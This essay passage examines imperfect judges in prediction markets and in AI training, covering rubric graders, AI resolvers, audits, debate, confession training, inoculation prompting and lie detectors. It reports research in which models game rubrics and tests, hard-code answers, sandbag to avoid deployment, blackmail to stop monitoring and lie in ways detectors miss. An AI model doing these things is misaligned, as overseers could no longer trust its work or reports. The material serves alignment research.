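Peer prediction is meant to work without a judge. Platforms and developers more often try to improve their judge by writing clearer rules, automating the decision, checking a sample of verdicts or giving the judge help. There is less to gain from predicting a more accurate judge's mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may still be predictable.

### When precise rules miss the question

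In February 2022, Kalshi notified its US regulator of a contract called "Will student loan debt be forgiven?" The contract's rules, *SDEBT* (Kalshi, 2022), defined broad-based relief in detail. For example, a plan had to offer a maximum benefit of at least $5,000, and it could exclude people above an income limit but not people outside certain careers. The rules gave ten examples of plans that would count and eight that wouldn't. They also required Congress to pass a law or the president to issue an executive order.

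On August 24, President Biden announced broad relief, but not through a law or an executive order. Kalshi emailed traders that a presidential memo or an Education Department rule wouldn't count, and that the contract would resolve as "No" unless a law or order followed. It apologised for the confusion. Good Judgment Open had a similar question with the same requirement and also closed it as "No".

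The rules left Kalshi's staff little discretion, so a trader who read them closely could work out the verdict. A trader who correctly predicted generous relief but relied on the title lost money. Going by the title alone, the right answer is less obvious than it seemed that August, because the Supreme Court struck down the plan in June 2023, before it had cancelled any debt. But under the rules, the contract would have resolved as "No" even if the plan had survived.

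Let T be the answer to the question people care about, C the answer under the written criteria, and V the verdict. The verdict can differ from T only if it differs from C or if C differs from T, so

P(V ≠ T) ≤ P(V ≠ C) + P(C ≠ T).

More detail usually reduces the first term on the right, because the judge has less to interpret. But it can increase the second, because each added condition may make the criteria differ from the question. Suppose the two terms are 10% and 2% for a loosely worded contract, and 1% and 8% for a detailed one. Traders who have read the detailed rules need to worry only about the 1%. Someone who reads the price to learn about student debt faces an error rate of up to 9%, not much better than the limit of 12% under loose wording.

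The Astral Codex Ten post *Mantic Monday* describes a similar problem with a Kalshi contract on how many people watched the 2025 Oscars. The contract was to resolve when a major news source published viewing figures. The New York Times published preliminary figures within minutes, without calling them preliminary, and reported higher ones the next day. Kalshi used the first figures, and traders who had bet on the correct ones lost.

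The post suggests that language models could write out more edge cases than people have the patience for, but better wording might not prevent most disputes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket questions, half of which traders later disputed. The best model told the two halves apart with 57% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from unexpected developments and conflicting reports, but the models may simply have been bad at spotting weak wording.

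### Rubrics for grading models

Developers who train models on open-ended tasks also have to choose between a vague standard and a detailed one. Many use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as whether a medical answer mentions a drug's main side effect. A language model checks whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share it marks as met.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. As a check, three leading models from different companies marked the answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met. With the weak grader, the share of these that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions.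 With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these mistakes, but of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Both graders accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, implied the required claim without stating it, or covered the right topic without making the right claim.

A stronger grader also can't fix the rubric. After medical training with the strong grader, the reference models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. This imbalance is understandable,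 because listing the facts a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. The reference models have biases of their own, but the same three models produced both results, so a reversal that large is hard to dismiss.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those answers without the rubric. Under the weak grader, this difference stopped shrinking at around the time the reference models' scores peaked, while the grader's own scores kept rising until near the end. Developers could use this plateau to decide when to stop training.

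In another experiment, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a grader by adding a bonus whenever an answer had a chosen feature. Models learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings. On an instruction-following task, they began exploiting a bonus for certain words after about 116 training steps, for a format after 301 and for self-praise after 478. Models exploited a feature sooner if it had appeared more often in good answers early in training, presumably because rewarding those answers also reinforced the feature. If that pattern holds generally, removing a grader's most absurd preferences could leave the ones that models exploit first.

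Some remedies change the rubric instead of the grader. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria at each training step. This reduces the reward for exploiting any one loophole, but it can't reward a quality that no criterion mentions. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubric before training starts.

### AI resolvers

An AI resolver has no bets on the outcome, unlike many of UMA's voters. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) tested one for Chainlink, a company that supplies data to blockchains. The system used GPT-4o and matched Polymarket's outcome on 89.3% of 1,660 past questions. It matched on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84.3% of political ones. It struggled with questions that involved timing and counting, such as whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March.

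Wen and colleagues tested models on a harder set, 259 Polymarket questions that traders had disputed. They told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA most often, on 89.6% of the questions.

Both results measure agreement with the existing judge. One disputed contract asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit. UMA's voters settled on "No", although the BBC and other outlets had described his outfit as a suit. A model that sided with the BBC on a question like that would count as wrong. A model could also score well by finding Polymarket's own note on a question, since UMA's voters nearly always follow those notes.

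Combining several models may help only slightly, and can make the results worse. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions, giving each the same evidence. The best single model matched Kalshi's verdict on 82.4% of questions, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence matched it on 83.4%. When the models read each other's reasoning and could change their answers, agreement with Kalshi fell to 76.1%, which Kota attributes to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers.

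The three models often made the same mistakes, with correlations between their errors of 0.53 to 0.69. By the usual formula for correlated judges, three such models provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. But when all three agreed with high confidence, as they did on 47% of questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. A platform could let the models settle those questions and send the rest to people. Newer models would probably do better on all these tests, but a platform would still need to know whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

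### When traders can query a copy of the judge

a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, by the political economist Andrew Hall, proposes fixing the exact model and prompt on a blockchain when someone creates a contract. Traders could inspect both before betting. Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes, but argues that traders can price in its habits, so "it has to be predictable" rather than perfect.

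That is a reasonable standard for fairness between traders. It doesn't make the price a good estimate of the truth, because traders who can run the judge on imagined news reports will push the price closer to r, the probability of a "Yes" verdict. Under UMA, traders have to guess how voters would treat a late disclosure. With a copy of the judge, they could test fifty versions in an afternoon, which might earn them more than investigating whether the event will happen.

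A copy of the judge also helps people who want to recover the truth from the price. They can run the copy on past cases with known answers, measure its error rates for each type of case, and correct the price for those errors.

Copies of the same model may behave differently, particularly if they search the web. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Qwen Max gave the same answer in all three runs on 96% of questions, but GPT-4o did so on 64%.

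More dangerously, a dishonest trader could privately test false stories on the copy until one changed the verdict, then plant that story where the real judge would look. Hall thinks this would be expensive with major news outlets but feasible with smaller sources. The people running a source can also corrupt it. *Mantic Monday* describes a Polymarket contract on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad. The contract relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research group. Hours before the contract resolved, the map falsely showed the town as captured, and the contract paid out on "Yes", as it would have if a better judge had read the same map.

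A trader with a copy of the judge is in much the same position as a model in training, which gets the grader's verdict on thousands of attempts. The planted-bias experiments show that a model can learn what the grader likes from that many verdicts, even when nobody tells it.

### Random audits

Some judges are trustworthy but too expensive to rule on every case. A platform can have such a judge rule on a few cases chosen at random, while forecasters predict how the judge would rule on each case. *Scaling prediction markets with meta markets* suggests that platforms employ a few professional resolvers this way, and credits Robin Hanson with a similar idea for court cases.

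*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes a small trial. Forecasters predicted how Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking claims in books, would evaluate claims about the Industrial Revolution. One claim was that Britain's laws had favoured industry more than continental Europe's had. The organisers then picked a random subset of the claims for her to research.

The combined forecast from people in the organisers' own networks scored about as well as giving 70% to something that then happened, while paid online workers scored about as badly as giving it 5%. Money spent on the network forecasters reduced uncertainty on important questions about 72% as much as money spent on Van Nostrand directly. The trial was small, and she saw some of the forecasters' comments before making her evaluations, which may have moved her towards their predictions. The scores also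 measure how well people predicted her evaluations, not how well they understood the Industrial Revolution.

The lower the audit rate, the more a platform has to pay per judged question to make careful work worthwhile. Suppose the audit rate, s, is the chance that the judge rules on a question, and a forecaster earns K dollars times any reduction in their Brier loss on judged questions. Research that is expected to reduce the loss by 0.09 is then worth 0.09 × s × K dollars. If the research takes $9 worth of time, K has to be at least $100 when the judge rules on every question, and at least $2,000 when the judge rules on 5% of them. The average payout is the same in both cases, because the platform pays 20 times as much on a twentieth of the questions. The judge does 95% less work at the lower rate, but forecasters' earnings depend much more on luck.

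A platform also has to decide what to do with the other 95%. Suppose a cheap judge rules on them, the platform scores those verdicts too, and the trusted judge is always right. A forecaster's best report is then

(1 − s)r + sq,

where r is the probability that the cheap judge rules yes and q is the probability of the truth. With q = 0.9 and r = 0.545, as in the earlier example of a judge who rejects many true claims, auditing 5% of questions raises the best report only from 0.545 to 0.563. An audited question would have to count about 116 times as much as an ordinary one to raise it to 0.85. It would be simpler not to score the unaudited questions at all, which makes q the best report at any audit rate.

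RLHF already resembles this arrangement, since raters judge a small sample and the reward model predicts the rest. But training pushes a policy towards outputs that the reward model overrates, while nobody picked the claims about the Industrial Revolution to fool the forecasters. Developers could avoid this by rewarding only the outputs that a trusted judge had checked. The policy couldn't predict which outputs would be checked, but it would get so little feedback that it might learn very slowly.

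Developers could instead keep a cheap grader and use audits to catch exploits. This works for common exploits but can miss rare ones. If a model produces 100,000 outputs and one in 1,000 exploits a flaw, auditing a random 1% of them would catch one case on average, with a 37% chance of catching none. If the first audit misses the exploit, training may make it common before a second audit finds it.

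In either version, the model still learns to satisfy a judge, so audits help only as far as the trusted judge is right.

### Debate and critique

Other methods help the judge with each case, through debate between two models or through critique, in which one model points out flaws in another's work. A model that lies may then have to defend its false claim against an opponent that knows as much as it does.

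One objection is that a better judge only moves the problem, because a model that might have predicted human answers instead of giving honest ones might now predict human judgments. The usual reply is that judging is easier than answering. A person who couldn't find the flaw in a long proof may be able to confirm it once a critic points to the line. The judge also faces a narrower question, such as which of two answers is better. But choosing the better answer can still depend on everything people care about, so predicting the judge might help the model as much as before.

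The reply still has some merit, because the loss added by honest reporting falls faster than the judge's error rate. In the earlier example, the judge wrongly rejected 40% of true claims, and honest reporting added 0.126 to the expected Brier loss. If a debate reduced that rate to 10%, r would rise to 0.815 and honest reporting would add only 0.007, about a seventeenth as much. This assumes that the debate doesn't make the judge accept more false claims.

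Experiments suggest that debate helps most when the debaters have information the judge lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), models debated questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel et al., 2024) also found a benefit on tasks where the judge lacked the debaters' information. On tasks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the results were mixed when debate was compared with letting the judge answer alone.

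*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes a critic that OpenAI trained to find bugs in ChatGPT's code. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported some that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic did alone and caught about as many real ones.

Kota's result shows that exchanging arguments can make answers worse when none of the models involved can reliably tell a good argument from a confident one. It doesn't test debate directly, because the models deliberated with one another and no separate judge weighed their arguments. Even if debate works well, a reporter in ELK could learn to simulate a person who had heard the debate.

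### Training on a weaker judge's labels

A strong model may not copy all the mistakes of a weaker judge. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model, the student, on those labels. They then measured how far the student's score rose from the small model's score towards that of a large model trained on correct labels. If the small model scores 60%, the student 75%, and the large model trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

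The students consistently did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, ordinary training recovered about a quarter of the gap. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. But on ChatGPT reward modeling, the task closest to RLHF, students rarely recovered more than a fifth of the gap.

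Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, even though they were trained to match every label. This is encouraging, given the ELK argument that a few predictable labelling errors can favour a human simulator. A student that can easily represent the right answer may learn to give it, because the right answer fits most of the labels and the supervisor's mistakes are hard to learn.

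Later work suggests that the benefit also depends on how much the two models differ. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that students gained more when their knowledge differed from their supervisors'. It also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as they became more capable, which would reduce the benefit.

A student that ignores a small model's errors could still reproduce those of a human judge. The OpenAI researchers warned that a large model has little reason to have learned how a small model makes mistakes, but it has read an enormous amount of human writing and may find human mistakes easy to imitate.

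## Can training reward honesty separately from pleasing the judge?

Some training methods are designed to keep the model from learning dishonesty even though the judge will make mistakes. Confession training adds a second report that is rewarded only for honesty. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that it may use an exploit, so that using it no longer violates instructions. Developers can also let a lie detector influence the reward.

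### Rewarding a separate confession

OpenAI researchers introduced confession training in December 2025. The model first answers a request as usual. It is then prompted to write a confession that lists what a good answer should have done, explains whether its own answer did so, and mentions any doubts or judgement calls. A separate language model judges whether the confession is honest, and the confession's reward depends only on that judgement. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers trained GPT-5 this way a quarter of the time, scoring only the confession in those cases.

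In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare a model's confession to an anonymous tip line. A model that cheated can earn a reward for admitting it and still keep the reward it got by cheating. If the admission lowered the answer's score, the model would have a reason to deny cheating.

A judge also scores the confession, so a model could learn to write whatever that judge believes. Barak and colleagues argue that the judge can make mistakes, as long as telling the truth is the easiest way to satisfy it. Suppose the judge accepts a truthful admission with probability c and a false denial with probability d. A model that has cheated then gets more reward on average by admitting it whenever c is greater than d.

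In their example, an honest attempt at a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while cheating has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. Suppose a false denial would also fool the confession judge half the time. The judge might accept 90% of truthful admissions, because the model can show exactly how it cheated and this is easy to check. The model would then earn the most reward on average by cheating and confessing.

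In one experiment, the same weak judge graded both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and the judge was bad at counting words. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence meant to have 12 words, whether or not it did. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers, but the confessions became almost 100% accurate. In one confession, the model admitted that the first sentence of a letter didn't appear to have the 12 words it had claimed.

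In January 2026, Barak and colleagues reported follow-up tests of a somewhat improved version of confession training, on tasks unlike those in training. When the model had misbehaved, confession training made it more likely to name the requirement it had broken instead of saying it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model hadn't misbehaved, because it had rarely accused itself falsely before training.

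The results got worse on one test, where the model could deliberately score badly because a score above 50% would block its deployment. In most of the missed cases, it admitted giving wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it was trying to avoid scoring above 50%. Anyone checking whether a model is tracking its judge most needs to know that reason.

ML Safety Newsletter reports that whenever GPT-5 failed to confess a violation, the cause was confusion rather than concealment. A model can't confess to a mistake it doesn't know about. It may also leave out things nobody asked about, which Barak and colleagues think its written reasoning is more likely to reveal. In their tests, a monitor often did worse when it read confessions instead of the model's reasoning, though many of these tests measured the influence of a hint rather than misbehaviour. But confessions work even when a model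 writes no reasoning. Their judge also doesn't need the right answers to the tasks, so developers can add confessions to ordinary training.

A model can also confess to something it didn't do. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers trained student models on other models' outputs and then questioned the students about hidden goals. The students' confession rates varied greatly with the question. One student whose teacher had no hidden goal still gave a specific and alarming confession, and the question largely determined its details. These students had not been through OpenAI's training, but the result is a good reason to check the evidence in a confession before believing it.

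For an ELK reporter, the argument for confessions fails in the cases that matter most. Suppose the reporter says the diamond is safe, although a thief has replaced it with a perfect fake. An honest confession would mention the fake but couldn't point to anything in the footage as evidence. The labeller would accept a denial and probably reject the admission, so d would be greater than c and training would reward the denial. Confessions could still help when the labeller has only overlooked something, because the reporter could say which frame to check. For the perfect fake, developers would have to hope that honesty learned on checkable confessions carried over.

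### Permission to use the exploit

Two groups introduced inoculation prompting in October 2025. Developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, train the model on examples of that behaviour, and then remove the instruction. They hope the model will learn to misbehave only when asked. Similarly, bluffing in poker, where the rules allow it, doesn't usually make someone less honest elsewhere.

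In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though it still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

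The other paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to cheating. The researchers trained a small model on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. They tried four instructions to cheat in this way. With two of them, the model later wrote correct programs more often than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. It had presumably learned to follow instructions and write valid Python. Instructions about unrelated matters, such as not using another programming language, worked much worse.

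Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that models trained by reinforcement learning could become more broadly misaligned after learning to cheat, for example by sabotaging safety research. Giving models permission to cheat largely prevented this. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced both results with Llama 3.3 70B, using 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Jose and Stastny then checked whether the models would misbehave in other ways, such as blackmailing someone to stop a monitoring system or framing a colleague for breaking the rules. Models that had cheated with permission behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat.

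Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, saw no measurable improvement in their replication, but they said that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made the result hard to interpret. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a strongly worded instruction reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three small models.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving a model permission to cheat in advance. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a helpful way for developers to find flaws. The model endorsed this view even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models given no permission. A model can therefore appear to sincerely approve of a behaviour without that approval controlling what it learns from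 practising it. This matters less for the similar documents that Højmark and colleagues used, because they did no further training before measuring behaviour.

It isn't clear why inoculation works. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of the project wrote that the original theory was about obedience, since the new instructions match what training rewards. This person now thinks the instruction makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training doesn't strengthen its inclination to cheat. Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. Instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. However, some instructions worked for the small model that learned to write correct programs, even though none of them had produced cheating before training.

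### What happens when the permission is gone

Inoculation can leave the unwanted behaviour in place but tie it to particular prompts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a loophole almost every time during training and almost never after the developers removed the inoculation instruction. However, a test with ordinary prompts can't show which other prompts would bring the behaviour back.

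Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for such prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, using an instruction to be evil as the inoculation. Even harmless-looking prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could then lead the trained model to give misaligned answers to unrelated questions. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. Restoring the training instruction produced misaligned answers about 12% of the time if the model had learned from its own outputs, and about 22% if it had learned from another model's. Learning from its own outputs is closer to how reinforcement learning works, so the risk may be lower there.

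Some of the benefit may come from using different prompts in training and testing. Riché and Warncke (2026) found in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can keep a learned behaviour from appearing under other prompts. The wanted behaviour may then appear less often too. The change of prompt can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated instructions did much worse in Wichers and colleagues' programming tests.

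Wichers and colleagues also reported that two of their six models became more willing to misbehave when asked. Protection seemed to weaken with longer training. Small changes in wording could matter too. In a test of sycophancy, telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

The developers also have to know which behaviour to name. Alex Mallen, a co-author of that study, notes that general permission has worked well in reinforcement learning, while training on fixed examples has needed instructions that describe the specific exploit. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* proposes a variation: developers instruct the model not to misbehave when it produces answers, then train it on those answers as if the instruction had allowed misbehaviour. This avoids encouraging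 the exploit while the model produces its training data.

Even when inoculation stops a model from pleasing the judge, it may not make the model tell the truth. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested this on maths problems where the user gave a wrong answer. Inoculation reduced agreement with the user by 20.9 percentage points on average when the instruction came after the user's message. But models properly corrected the user in fewer than 0.6% of responses under every condition. Instead, they refused, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree while keeping the user's mistake.

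Inoculation is similarly limited against reward-seeking, which grew during o3's training. Højmark and colleagues say it can partly help by bringing the intended behaviour closer to the rewarded one. A model that follows instructions may then get as much reward as a reward-seeker, but no more.

An inoculated ELK reporter would have the same problem. Developers could tell it during training to say what a labeller would believe, then drop that instruction and ask what really happened. The labels would contain no information about how to answer that question, so an honest answer would have to come from something the model had learned earlier. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes a method meant to preserve a connection between the weak judge's labels and the answers developers want, but the method has been tested only in two small experiments.

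Giving human forecasters permission to chase points at others' expense would probably do more harm than good. Some forecasting communities disapprove of the practice, and permission would presumably encourage it. Forecasters would also keep earning points for it, whereas a model's training rewards stop when training ends, so developers can hope that the exploit stops too.

### Training with a lie detector

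Developers can also use a lie detector, which reads a model's internal states, to help decide which answers to reward. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) simulated cheap labellers who preferred a lie if they didn't notice it. When the detector flagged an answer, a more expensive and reliable labeller reviewed it. A lie that the detector missed still earned the most reward.

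Some of the resulting models were honest, and others lied in ways the detector missed. Models were more likely to be honest when the detector was more accurate, when they had less opportunity to explore different answers, and when training kept them closer to an honest starting model. Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, also found both outcomes in a more realistic setting, where models learned on their own to cheat on programming tasks.

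This arrangement makes the detector part of the judge, so the model can exploit the detector's predictable mistakes just as it can exploit a labeller's. It also makes the detector less useful as an independent check, which is why Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping another monitor out of training. Confessions carry a similar risk, because punishing the behaviour that a confession revealed would create an incentive for the model to stop confessing.

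For an ELK reporter, people could train the detector only on lies they can label, which leaves out any fake they can't detect. The method could work only on forecasters that are AI models.

### Paying traders to flag unclear rules

A prediction market could keep its payouts unchanged and offer a separate bounty for finding gaps in the rules. Before the deadline in the Strategy market, for example, someone could have asked what would happen if the company sold bitcoin in May and announced it in June. Staff wouldn't have needed to know anything about Strategy's plans to see that the rules didn't clearly cover this case. Paying traders for their reasons would be harder, because they could again write whatever the judge found convincing.

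A trader who notices a gap in the rules can also keep quiet and bet on how the resolver will fill it. If keeping quiet is worth $300 and staff accept 60% of valid reports, the bounty has to be more than $500 to make reporting worthwhile. In a large market, keeping quiet could be worth far more than any reasonable bounty, although people without a position would have less to lose by reporting. The bounty also isn't separate from the bet, because a report may lead the platform to clarify the rules, which moves the price. Traders will therefore want to report the gaps whose likely clarification helps them. A model's confession doesn't change the reward for its answer in this way.

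Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a similar choice in training. A model had to say whether a program was correct. It earned b for saying "correct", whether or not this was true, and r for saying "buggy" and giving an input that made the program fail. If the model could find such an input for a buggy program with probability p, reporting the bug earned more reward on average than bluffing that the program was correct whenever pr was greater than b. One model started with p = 0.735, so r had to be more than about 1.36 times b. Across programming, logic and maths tasks, no run that started with pr greater than b ended with the model mostly bluffing. On one logic task, a simple probe could still read the right answer from a model that had learned to bluff.

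Just below the threshold, honesty depended on whether the model could get more reward by improving. On the same logic task, with pr at 95% of b, all four runs with a real checker recovered from an early fall in honesty and ended 68–85% honest. In four other runs, the researchers rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the same average rate as at the start, and honesty collapsed in all of them. A trader might likewise get better at finding gaps if the platform paid only for real ones.

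The comparison fails when the reward for honesty is too large. With pr at three times b, two programming models ended up calling about half of the correct programs buggy. They received no reward for this, because no input can expose a bug that isn't there, and they would have received b for saying "correct". A trader who understood the payment rule would have no reason to make that mistake. The models made it because rewarding them for saying "buggy" about faulty programs also changed what they said about correct ones.
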